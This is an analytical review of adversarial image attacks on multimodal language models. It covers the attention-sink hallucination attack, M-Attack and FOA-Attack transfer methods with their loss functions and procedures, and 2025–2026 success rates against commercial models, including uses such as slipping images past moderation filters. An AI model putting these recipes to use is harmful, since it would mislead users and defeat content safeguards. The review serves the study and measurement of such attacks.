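*Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented a "hallucination attack", which makes a model's description of an image less reliable without replacing the scene. The attacked model adds more objects, attributes and relationships that are not in the photograph, though in most of the published examples it still names the main subject. The attack strengthens MLLMs' existing tendency to rely less on the image in the later parts of a long description than in the first parts. The attacker does not supply a false sentence or a target picture.

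### Attention sinks

To produce each new token, a language model combines information from all the tokens before it, including the image tokens. It gives each earlier token a weight, called its attention, and these weights add up to one. An attention sink is a token of little meaning, such as a comma or a full stop, that receives a large share of the attention from nearly all later tokens. On a grid of attention weights with one row for each new token and one column for each earlier token, a sink appears as a bright vertical stripe. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) described the effect in text-only models, where the first few tokens are the sinks. One explanation is that the weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus goes to tokens that are always available.

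Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) linked sinks to hallucination in MLLMs in *OPERA*. They found stripes inside the generated descriptions, often at full stops or quotation marks, and false content often began within ten tokens of one. In descriptions of 5,000 photographs, passages that followed more sinks mentioned more objects absent from the picture. Huang and colleagues suggested that a sink acts as a summary of the preceding text, and that later tokens attend to this summary and too little to the image tokens at the start of the sequence. A single token cannot hold everything in a picture, so the model adds objects that usually occur with those it has already mentioned, such as cars after a road.

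Wang and colleagues traced the habit to instruction tuning, the training stage in which an MLLM learns to answer requests about images. They used CLIP to measure how similar each sentence in two public collections of training answers was to its image. Similarity fell markedly after the first few sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4V had written these answers, and they tended to add a general summary, trivial details or background knowledge after describing the image. One answer about three zebras went on to discuss the educational role of zoos. A model trained on such answers learns to continue in the same way, even when its vision encoder cannot detect the details it is supposed to describe.

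In the models' own descriptions, sentences after a sink also matched the image less well than those before it. In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of the sinks were punctuation marks, articles and similar tokens. The internal vectors of sinks were also more similar to the average vector of the image and the request than those of other tokens, which fits the idea that sinks summarise the input.

This evidence shows only an association. Later sentences in a description have more sinks before them simply because of their position, and they would probably match the image less well anyway, because the obvious content has already been described. Not all sinks are harmful. *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (2025) reports that dense sinks among the image tokens help prevent hallucination, and that strengthening them in a model's early layers reduces it. Hallucination seems to depend on whether attention stays on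 the image. Similarly, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, which studies text-only models, treats sinks as a sign that a model has moved from using its input to relying on patterns from training.

### How the attack works

The attacker needs an open model as a surrogate, because the method uses the model's internal vectors, attention weights and gradients. In each round, the surrogate describes the current version of the image. The attacker then looks for the generated token that is most likely to become a sink. Let hᵢ be the internal vector of generated token i at a chosen layer, and h̄ the average vector of all the image and request tokens. The chosen token k is the one most similar to that average:

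k = argmaxᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

Two losses then turn this token into a stronger sink. The attention loss is a cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a set of weights is from the desired one. It falls as the tokens from k onwards, whose attention weights form the matrix A′, concentrate their attention on k:

L_attn = CE(A′, k)

The embedding loss makes the vector of k more similar to the average input, up to a threshold σ:

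L_emb = max(0, σ − cos(h_k, h̄))

Above the threshold this loss is zero, so the attacker gains nothing from further similarity. Wang and colleagues wanted the sink to carry only part of the information in the input, since a complete summary might keep the description accurate. With α as the relative weight of the second loss, the whole problem is

minimise L_attn + α · L_emb, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker solves it with projected gradient descent and chooses k again in each round because the description changes with the image. Wang and colleagues used budgets of 2, 5 and 8 out of 255 levels, while attacks on commercial models usually use 16.

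In one example, LLaVA-1.5 at first described a man at a table with a bowl of cereal, and the strongest candidate for a sink was the word "items". By the eighteenth round, the sink was a full stop and the description had changed to a woman holding a box of cereal, though neither loss specifies a woman. Unlike the attack on whole surrogate models in the Bard study, this method does not require the attacker to specify a false sentence in advance. This saves work, but the attacker cannot choose which false details appear.

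### Measured effect

Wang and colleagues attacked four open models: InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. They used each model to compute images, then tested those images on all four. They also sent images to two small commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

For scoring they used HalluBench, a benchmark of 200 annotated photographs that *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had introduced under another name. GPT-4 checks each sentence of the model's description against a list of what each region of the photograph shows and extra facts that people have added. The hallucinated-sentence rate is the share of sentences in a description that contain something false, averaged over all images. The hallucinated-word rate is the corresponding share of words. It apparently counts every word of a sentence that contains something false, since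 GPT-4 gives one verdict per sentence.

The results also depend on how the model selects tokens. Greedy search always takes the most likely next token, beam search develops several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the highest-scoring one, and nucleus sampling picks at random from the more likely tokens. The table gives the rates of hallucinated sentences with beam search. Its last three columns show the highest rate among the strengths or surrogates that Wang and colleagues tried.

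| Model | Unaltered image | Random noise | Attack computed on the same model | Attack computed on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 61.8% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% | 63.9% |

The largest black-box effect came from images computed on LLaVA-1.5 and shown to Shikra. The share of hallucinated sentences rose from 52.95% to 63.85%, and the share of hallucinated words from 53.16% to 65.90%. Shikra's captions were about 46 words long, in three sentences. The number of hallucinated sentences per caption rose from 1.56 to 1.94, or about two more in every five captions.

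Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred better between models with the same type of vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra both use a CLIP encoder, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use another type. Wang and colleagues report rises of 3.40% and 5.32% in hallucinated words for the two commercial models. People who sorted the errors by type found that the open models more often invented content under attack, while the commercial ones more often got attributes or relationships wrong.

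The attacked descriptions remained fluent, with GPT-4 rating their language much the same as before the attack, and they were about as long. An earlier attack had increased hallucination by preventing the model from stopping, which made answers about eight times longer and therefore easy to notice.

### How far the measurements support the claim

The abstract of *Mirage in the Eyes* describes a significant threat to critical applications. Its most striking figure is that 75.74% of LLaVA-1.5's words were hallucinated under attack with beam search, but the rate was already 71.68% on unaltered images. The captions produced under attack were also shorter, so they contained slightly fewer hallucinated words, about 75 each compared with 79.

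The absolute rates depend heavily on the test, so it is mainly comparisons within one set-up that are informative. With greedy search instead of beam search, LLaVA-1.5's word rate on unaltered images was only 48.11%, a change more than twice as large as any attack on that model produced in the experiment. *Beyond Hallucinations* had measured a hallucinated-sentence rate of 36.7% for LLaVA-1.5 on its 200 photographs, compared with 59.62% here, both with beam search. The judging is also strict. According to Huang and colleagues, who used the same procedure, GPT-4 counts any deviation from the annotations in number, colour, location, activity or direction as a hallucination.

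Even those comparisons involve small differences. Wang and colleagues do not state how many photographs they used, but if they used all 200, each rate for LLaVA-1.5 is based on about 900 sentences. The difference between two such rates would then have a margin of error of about four and a half points, which is about the size of most of the measured rises.

Tests with random noise indicate more directly how much the rates vary by chance. On MiniGPT-4, noise of 2/255 raised the hallucinated-sentence rate by 5.22 points, compared with 6.46 for the best attack on the same model. No image transferred from another model raised the rate as much as this noise did. But noise of 8/255 raised it by only 0.57 points. If noise itself caused hallucination, stronger noise should have caused more, so most of the 5.22-point increase was probably due to chance.

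The attack increases hallucination in these models, though usually by only a few points. Wang and colleagues tested the attack and noise on four models at three strengths with three ways of choosing words, which gives 36 comparisons with unaltered images for each. The attack raised the hallucinated-sentence rate in all 36, by 4.4 points on average. Noise raised it in 15 and lowered it by half a point on average. In the transfer tests, the rate rose in 35 of 36 cases, with an average rise of 4.3 points. The large rise in the transfer from LLaVA-1.5 to Shikra appeared with all three ways of choosing words, at 10.9, 10.7 and 9.6 points. Wang and colleagues ran the noise comparison only on the open models, so the rises of 3.40% and 5.32% on the commercial ones are harder to interpret.

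They also tested the GPT-4 judge against two human experts, who marked false passages in four sets of descriptions. Under attack, hallucination in MiniGPT-4 rose by 2.78 points according to the experts and 2.96 according to GPT-4. For LLaVA-1.5, the experts found a rise of 5.14 points, while GPT-4's figure was about 50% higher, at 7.87. The experts thus confirmed that hallucination increased in both models. This check covered attacks on the surrogate itself, not transferred images or commercial models. *Beyond Hallucinations* had reported about 95% accuracy for the judge, based on a check of around 250 sentences describing 20 photographs.

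Results were weaker for question answering. On OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, accuracy fell by up to 9 points, but it rose by up to 3 points in 8 of 48 combinations of surrogate, target and budget. Wang and colleagues suggest that limitations in the human reference answers may explain these improvements. Chance is another likely reason. The scores move in steps of a third of a point, as they would with 100 questions and partial credit in thirds. A score from 100 questions is uncertain by nearly ten points either way, although comparing the same questions before and after the attack reduces the uncertainty.

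The *Mirage-in-the-Eyes* code page offers the source code only on request and for research, and Wang and colleagues keep the attacked images confidential. These precautions are reasonable, but they make it harder for other groups to repeat the experiments and verify effects this small.

### Existing remedies for hallucination under attack

Wang and colleagues tested five of the existing methods for reducing ordinary hallucination. OPERA, which Huang and colleagues proposed along with their analysis of sinks, runs during beam search. It lowers the score of any candidate text in which a sink appears and, if all candidates have one, goes back to the sink and chooses different words. VCD compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a distorted copy, and gives less weight to words that the model would have produced anyway. Less is More retrains the model to stop earlier.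 LRV-Instruction retrains it on examples that include questions with false premises. LURE uses a second model to revise the finished description.

| Remedy | Model | Hallucinated sentences, unaltered images | Hallucinated sentences, attacked images (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.3% | 55.9% |
| VCD | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.4% | 62.4% |
| Less is More | LLaVA-1.5 | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| OPERA | MiniGPT-4 | 43.7% | 60.8% |
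| LRV-Instruction | MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| LURE | MiniGPT-4 | 48.6% | 60.0% |

Hallucination rose in every case, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the attack had broken all five remedies. This is nearly right for OPERA on MiniGPT-4, where the remedy had brought the rate well below the 58.1% of ordinary beam search and the attack cancelled the gain. On LLaVA-1.5, however, the rate with OPERA under attack was 55.9%, still below the 59.6% for ordinary beam search on unaltered images. The LRV-Instruction result is weak evidence about the attack, because in this test MiniGPT-4 hallucinated more with LRV-Instruction than without it even on unaltered images.

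OPERA was designed to suppress sinks, but it did not stop an attack that creates them. Wang and colleagues suggest that it recognises only naturally occurring sinks. A simpler explanation may be that the perturbation also distorts the image vectors. OPERA cannot correct such distortion because it examines the attention between generated words and ignores the attention paid to the image.

The last remedy they tried supports this second explanation. They made the model end its description just before the first sink. InstructBLIP's captions of unaltered images then shrank from 103 words to 47, and the share of hallucinated words dropped from 77% to 53%. For attacked images the share was still 70%. If the detector worked, these captions contained no text after a sink, yet the attack still raised their hallucination rate by 17 points, so much of the damage must have happened before any sink appeared.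 The cereal example fits this too, because the model had already described the man as a woman in its opening sentence. Optimising for sinks evidently produces images that increase hallucination, but the sinks may not be the main cause.

Early stopping also removes much useful description. *Mirage in the Eyes* reports in its text that early stopping reduced length by 45.36% and quality by 63.67%, but its tabulated results show that these are the percentages InstructBLIP kept. Length therefore fell by about 55% and quality by about 36%.

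### Later hallucination attacks

*GHOST* (2025), a later method, generates new images designed to make a model report an object that is not there, such as a boat or a knife. In tests on models including LLaVA-1.6 and GLM-4.1 Thinking, about 18% to 49% of the starting samples led to a successful image, depending on the model and the object. This method gives an attacker more control than the sink attack does because the attacker picks the false object.

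*Attention Hijacking* (2026) also manipulates attention, but steers the model towards a chosen response. In its hallucination test, the attack tried to make the model answer every question by saying that the image was empty. Each image was optimised on one question and tested on five others, and the effect carried over better than with earlier methods. This answer is much easier to recognise as a failure than an invented detail in a plausible caption. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) tries to stop the model attending to the parts of the image it would normally focus on. It alters only about 21% of the image area, within a budget of 8/255, and was tested on open models such as Qwen2-VL and InternVL.

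*Mirage in the Eyes* tested its attack on the commercial models GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are several generations old. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) searches automatically for inputs that cause hallucination in newer models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3. But it uses new kinds of test input, so its results do not show whether the perturbations from *Mirage in the Eyes* still work. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), lists using images to create extra attention sinks as a known kind of attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports less object hallucination when developers combine CLIP with encoders trained to withstand perturbations.

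### Added falsehoods and replaced scenes

The sink attack does a different kind of damage from the targeted attacks that preceded it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a dog leaps for a frisbee at a swimming pool. After the attack, InstructBLIP still described the dog, the leap and the frisbee, but placed them in a stadium with a large audience. In another, LLaVA-1.5 correctly described a clock tower but added a person standing at its foot. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows targeted attacks on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 that aim to replace the whole scene. One uses a photograph of a pizza and a target picture of elephants. In another, the models' descriptions of a buckle shifted towards a cat in a bathroom.

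Someone who knows roughly what a photograph shows will notice if a description mentions elephants instead of a pizza, but might accept an extra bystander, because it fits the rest of the description and the other details are correct. A cautious user who checks the main subject would therefore catch a replaced scene but not an added detail. A user who cannot see the picture may be unable to catch either.

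For most attackers, though, making the model describe a different scene is more useful. Someone who wants a moderation filter to approve a particular photograph, or a software agent to misread a page in a particular way, has to control what the model reports. The sink attack makes descriptions less reliable but doesn't give the attacker that control. It also adds only a few points to an error rate that was already high in the models tested, so users had good reason to check the details even without an attack. Models hardly ever describe a different scene unless they are attacked. Bard, for example, had identified the main object in all 100 unaltered photographs.

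The success rate of one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to that of the other. If a caption describes the pizza correctly but invents two people eating it, a study of targeted attacks counts the attack as a failure, while HalluBench would record a false sentence. Attacks can also do harm by omission. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) studies this by hiding an object from the model without causing it to invent something in the object's place. The description can then omit what the user needed to know even though every sentence in it is true.

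## Matching image crops: high success on commercial models, 2025

In March 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues presented M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. By their count, it made GPT-4o give a description close to that of a picture the attacker had chosen in 95 of 100 tests. The best earlier method, AnyAttack, succeeded in 42 on the same model. M-Attack is a pure transfer attack that uses open CLIP encoders as surrogates. The paper's title cites a success rate of over 90%, but how impressive that is depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced every commercial model in these tests, so the scores in this section are for 2025 products.

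### Why earlier perturbations failed

Li and colleagues began by examining failed adversarial images from AttackVLM, AnyAttack and the method that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard. The perturbations were spread almost uniformly and looked like diffuse noise, or at best like rough shapes without detail.

The commercial models often gave vague answers to these images, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Li and colleagues put the share of vague answers at around 20%, but their detailed figures range from 6% for AttackVLM on GPT-4o to 76% for AnyAttack on Gemini 2.0. The earlier attacks therefore often spoiled Gemini's description of the original picture without making it describe the target instead.

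The usual objective helps explain this because it compares one vector per image. Many noise patterns can bring the two vectors together in one encoder, but few of them do so in another. When Li and colleagues matched whole images to whole images, they got the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of overfitting in 2023 when they matched photographs directly to captions.

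### Cropping the image at every step

M-Attack changes one thing in the usual procedure. At each step, the attacker cuts a random rectangle out of the attacked image, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the piece to full size. The attacker then computes how to change the pixels in that piece so that its vector moves towards the vector of the target picture, or of a random crop of the target. The next step uses a different rectangle. After a few hundred steps, the accumulated changes form the perturbation. With T and T′ for the random crops of the two images and fⱼ for the m surrogate encoders, the attacker solves

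maximise (1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(T(x + δ)), fⱼ(T′(x_target)) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where each step draws new crops.

Cropping, like the random resizing and shifting in attacks on classifiers, removes patterns that depend on one exact position. The remaining patterns have to push the encoder towards the target from many positions and at many sizes, as a recognisable shape would. Crops this large nearly always overlap, so successive steps keep working on shared content, while the parts that don't overlap add new detail. The perturbation becomes densest at the centre of the image, which falls inside almost every crop. Fragments of the target are visible in the magnified perturbations that Li and colleagues printed.

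The three surrogates were CLIP encoders that divide an image into square patches measuring 14, 16 and 32 pixels on a side. A 224-by-224-pixel image is therefore split into 256, 196 and 49 patches, respectively. The encoders with small patches contribute fine detail, and the one with large patches contributes overall structure. As in earlier ensembles, averaging across the surrogates also favours changes that work on all three. Li and colleagues hypothesised that an unknown commercial encoder is likely to share whatever the three have in common.

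Most attacks failed when the attacked image was not cropped, whereas leaving the target image uncropped made little difference. Random rotations and shifts, which also change the region the encoder processes, worked reasonably well in place of cropping, but random colour changes did not. Crops of only 10% to 40% of the image lowered success on GPT-4o from 95% to 57% and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to zero. Using a single encoder lowered success by about 40%.

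A year later, the same group showed that the method is inefficient. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients from consecutive crops and found them almost at right angles, even in the region the crops shared. These encoders cut the image along a fixed grid, so a shift of a few pixels changes the content of every patch, which changes the gradient. Cropping the target image makes this worse because it changes what the attack is trying to match at every step. Their second version of the attack averages the gradients from several crops before changing the image.

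### Results on the models of early 2025

Li and colleagues used 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, and the common perturbation budget of 16/255. The first column of figures below gives the success rate as judged by a language model. The others give the share of descriptions that contained at least one, more than half, or all of the keywords people had assigned to the target picture.

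| Target model | Judged a success | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 78% | 59% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
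| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 30% | 20% | 6% |

Three of these models (o1 and the two "thinking" versions) write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this did not protect them. Li and colleagues suggest that the models reason only in text, after a vision component much like that of the ordinary models has already misread the picture.

Claude was the clear exception. On a larger set of 1,000 images, M-Attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 on only 19%, slightly fewer than AnyAttack's 21%. Li and colleagues thought that Claude might depend more on a consistent overall picture than on detail, because removing the encoder with the largest patches reduced success on Claude from 26% to 3%, but on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%. This is a guess about a closed system, based on 100 images. Claude's resistance also did not last. Among 2026 models, M-Attack does far better against Claude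 Sonnet 5.5 than against GPT-6 Astra.

A smaller perturbation budget reduced success on all three models. At 8/255 the rates were 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5, and at 4/255 they were 26%, 11% and 1%.

### FOA-Attack: matching the parts of two images

Image encoders like CLIP's compute a vector for each patch of an image and a summary vector for the whole image. M-Attack compares only the summary vectors. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FOA-Attack, which also compares the patch vectors.

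Patch vectors are numerous and repetitive, since a sky can fill dozens of patches, so Jia and colleagues first group them into three or five clusters per image and represent each cluster by its centre. They then have to decide which cluster of the attacked image should imitate which cluster of the target. For this they use optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move goods from a set of suppliers to a set of customers. The cost of pairing two clusters is one minus their similarity, and πₐᵦ is the share of attacked cluster a that goes to target cluster b:

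minimise Σₐ Σᵦ πₐᵦ · (1 − similarityₐᵦ)

Every cluster on both sides has to be used up completely, and this condition is what makes the method useful. Suppose the attacked photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the target shows a boat on water, with two clusters each and these similarities:

| | Boat | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If each part of the attacked image simply moved towards its nearest counterpart, both would move towards the water, and nothing would push the image towards the boat. Optimal transport does not allow that. With a weight of one half on each cluster, pairing the lawn with the water and the dog with the boat costs ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.30. The opposite pairing costs ½ · 0.7 + ½ · 0.3 = 0.50. The cheaper plan wins, so the attack changes the region of the dog towards the boat, which is presumably what the attacker cares about. (The algorithm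 that Jia and colleagues use finds a softened version of this plan. With their smoothing it puts about 88% of the weight on the cheaper pairing and 12% on the other, for a total cost of 0.32.)

The full loss adds this transport term to the ordinary comparison of the summary vectors. Jia and colleagues also stopped weighting the encoders equally. At each step, they give more weight to the encoder whose loss is falling most slowly, so that the easiest one to fool does not dominate. A successor, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), uses "unbalanced" transport, which relaxes the requirement that every cluster be fully matched.

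On 1,000 images, under a stricter criterion than Li and colleagues used, FOA-Attack succeeded on 75.1% with GPT-4o and M-Attack on 60.3%. The rates were 77.3% and 60.8% on GPT-4.1, 53.4% and 44.8% on Gemini 2.0, and 11.9% and 6.0% on Claude 3.5. Chance cannot explain gaps this large on so many images. It is less certain that the patch matching explains them, because FOA-Attack tries again with five clusters when a first attempt with three fails, while M-Attack makes only one attempt. In a test on 100 images with GPT-4o, M-Attack scored 73% and FOA-Attack limited to three clusters scored 76%. Allowing the second attempt raised FOA-Attack's score to 81%, but took more than twice the computing time of M-Attack. The attacker also needs a way to learn that the first image failed, such as submitting it.

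These tests do not support the earlier impression that larger models are safer. M-Attack succeeded on 21% of images with Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and on nearly three times as many with GPT-4o.

The two papers report very different results for the older method, AttackVLM. Li and colleagues found that it succeeded on 2% of images with GPT-4o, whichever of the three CLIP encoders they used. Jia and colleagues reported 69.9% with the same large encoder and the same threshold for success. The groups agree that M-Attack works, and Jia and colleagues' figure for it under those conditions, 86.8%, is the same as the one Li and colleagues reported for 1,000 images. A different judge or data set is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap for AttackVLM. But Jia and colleagues' table of keyword matches gives AttackVLM only 7% with that encoder, which fits the 2% result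 but not the 69.9%. If the higher figure is right, a carefully run whole-image attack already fooled GPT-4o most of the time, and cropping added less than the original comparison implies.

### From captions to questions and text

Nearly all of these tests ask the model for a short description. An attack can pass such a test by changing the main subject, but users also want to know other things. Hu, Yu and colleagues added two harder tasks, answering open-ended questions about the image and reading text in it, in *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models* (workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2025). They improved transfer by changing the surrogate models, the loss and the data.

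For captions, they reported success rates of up to 84.8% on GPT-4o and 47.1% on Claude 3.5 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. M-Attack had reached 82% and 5% respectively at that budget, though the two groups may not have counted successes the same way. If the Claude figure holds up, M-Attack's low success rate on Claude 3.5 was partly due to limitations of the attack itself.

For text recognition, the success rates fell to 31% on GPT-4o and 24% on Claude 3.5, although Hu and colleagues allowed a perturbation twice as large. This task is probably harder because an attacker who wants the model to see "a street market" can aim for any of thousands of pictures, while a false price or name works only if the model reads every character as intended. Encoders trained to match photographs with captions are also less likely to represent individual letters the same way. Still, a success rate of about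 one in four matters for anyone who relies on a model to read labels or mail.

### What "over 90%" means

Li and colleagues scored M-Attack with a language model that compares descriptions of the attacked image and the target picture, as Nie and colleagues later did for their own attack. But Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success, while Nie and colleagues required more than 0.5. Under the judge's instructions, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 are for texts that are "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 are for descriptions of the same subject from a different perspective or with details missing, and higher scores are for closer matches. If the target shows a child eating cake, a description of a family at dinner might well score above 0.3 and count as a success.

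Jia and colleagues chose 0.5 as their threshold because it requires the same subject. They also published results for other thresholds, all on the same 1,000 images:

| Score must exceed | GPT-4o, M-Attack | GPT-4o, FOA-Attack | Gemini 2.0, M-Attack | Gemini 2.0, FOA-Attack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 94.8% | 75.5% | 86.7% | 17.9% | 28.4% |
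| 0.5 | 60.3% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 53.4% | 6.0% | 11.9% |
| 0.7 | 38.8% | 57.9% | 26.6% | 41.5% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 23.6% | 37.2% | 14.7% | 25.4% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The 95% success rate for GPT-4o falls to 87% with more images and to 60% if the description has to share the target's subject. The first drop is larger than chance would normally produce. Jia and colleagues found a similar gap for M-Attack, which succeeded 73% of the time on their 100-image test and 60% on the full set. Small test sets seem to have inflated the success rates of these attacks.

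Li and colleagues report the effect of the threshold in a similar table in their appendix. Their success rates are the same at 0.4 as at 0.5, and the same at 0.6 as at 0.7, so the judge apparently gives only a few different scores. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4, however, lowers the rate on GPT-4o from 87% to 61%, so about a quarter of all the images count as successes at 0.3 but not at 0.4.

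Even the low threshold of 0.3 filters out most random pairs. One largely ineffective attack in Jia and colleagues' comparison passed it in only 1% to 3% of cases on commercial models. A stricter threshold is not always better, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph can differ enough to score below 0.9.

Li and colleagues devised the keyword-matching rate to try to make the measurement more objective. In earlier studies, researchers judged for themselves what the target's "main object" was and whether the answer named it. Li and colleagues had people choose several keywords for each target picture in advance, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then looked for each keyword, or a word of similar meaning, in the description, and the researchers checked a fifth of its results by hand. They report the rate at three levels of strictness so that readers can choose among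 them.

At the loosest level, one keyword is enough, so a description of a kid on a swing would count for matching "kid" even if it didn't mention the cake. GPT-4o mentioned a target keyword in 82 of the 100 cases, fewer than the 95 that the judge counted as successes, so at least 13 of those successes contained none of the keywords. At the strictest level, the rate was 13%, but a good description of the target picture might also leave out one of its keywords. The natural comparison would be the share of keywords that the same model mentions when it describes the target picture itself. The middle level, which requires more than half of the keywords, is probably the fairest. GPT-4o's rate at that level was 54%, close to the judge's rate at a threshold of 0.5.

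Because the two measures are so different, their agreement on somewhat over half is better evidence than either headline figure. It also overturns the belief, still reasonable at the end of 2024, that an outsider could rarely choose what a leading commercial model would see in an image. The M-Attack group's 2026 paper lists as a limitation that both measures only approximate whether an answer carries the target's meaning.

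Neither measure checks whether the original content has disappeared from the description. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) object in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* that a description can keep the original content, add the target, and still score high. The judge's instructions support this objection, since they call for a high score when one text only adds information that does not contradict the other. If an attacker wants the model to report a cat instead of a dog, an answer that mentions both can therefore count as a success.

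Their own, stricter test requires the model to name the target as the main object, confirm that the target is present and deny that the original is, in answer to three separate questions. They attacked an open model, Qwen3-VL, with full access to its weights. With a budget of 4/255, the model confirmed the target in 80.6% of 469 image pairs but passed the whole test in only 38.2%. At 8/255 the figures were 98.3% and 64.4%. The attack therefore often added the target without fully replacing the original. Many answers merged both pictures into one plausible scene, and traces of the original survived even in some full successes, such as a tabby cat from the target lying on the sunlit steps of the original dog photograph. Because the attackers had the weights, these rates don't measure how well an attack transfers to a closed model.

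Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, found a much wider gap with a different kind of attack, which tries to make open models output a chosen phrase. The attack altered 66.4% of the answers but produced any content related to the phrase in only 0.76%.

The wording of the request matters too. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) still uses the same judging rules and asks the target model for a single sentence of at most 20 words. A sentence that short can describe little beyond the main subject, so the model is likely to leave out whatever remains of the original picture, and the judge then can't score it.

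A mixed description is enough for an attacker who wants the model to report a false object. But getting a forbidden picture past a filter requires the original content to disappear from the answer, so the published rates probably overstate the chances of doing that. An average over 1,000 images also matters less to an attacker who tests pictures beforehand and uses only those that worked.

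## Attacks on the models of 2026

The attacks that had worked on GPT-4o in 2025 became about half as effective against OpenAI's later models but much more effective against Anthropic's. The change is clearest for M-Attack, which moves random crops of a photograph towards crops of a target picture. Several groups ran it on successive models, all counting a similarity score above 0.5 as a success. With GPT-4o, it had succeeded on about 60% of images. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.6% on GPT-5, but Nie and colleagues measured only 29.1% on GPT-5.4. On Claude, the rate rose from 3.5–6% with Claude 3.5 to 42.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

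Zhao and colleagues, who developed M-Attack, found the same divergence with a different measure, the share of descriptions that contain more than half of the target picture's keywords. M-Attack's rate was 65% on GPT-5 and 34% on GPT-6 Astra. On Claude, it rose from 16% with version 3.7 to 71% with Sonnet 5.5. These figures do not show why the rates differ. The reason could be the vision encoder, the training or the way each service prepares an image.

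Newer attacks have since reversed much of the drop in success rates against OpenAI's models. O-Attack, which Nie and colleagues introduced in September 2026, succeeded on 77.2% of images against GPT-5.4.

### Seven attacks on the same models

Nie and colleagues ran seven transfer attacks, O-Attack and six earlier methods, on 24 models. They used 1,000 photographs, 1,000 target pictures and the usual perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for some of the models.

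| Target model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7% | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 1.2% | 17.0% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 47.2% | 70.6% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 1.7% | 12.6% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 23.4% | 49.2% |
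| Average of ten "frontier" models | 2.1% | 36.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 77.1% |

O-Attack had the highest rate on every model. Its lead was largest where the other attacks did badly. It beat the next best attack by 31 points on GPT-5.4, but by only 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, which is not among the ten models in the average, was the most resistant of all 24 models.

The published charts use shortened labels that make some models sound more powerful than they are. "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet rather than the larger Opus, and "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of Flash-Lite, a lightweight version. The model labelled "Grok 4.3" in the main results appears in the list of tested models only as Grok 4.1 Fast. The 77.1% average therefore covers both large and small commercial models, and it is weak evidence about Google's best model.

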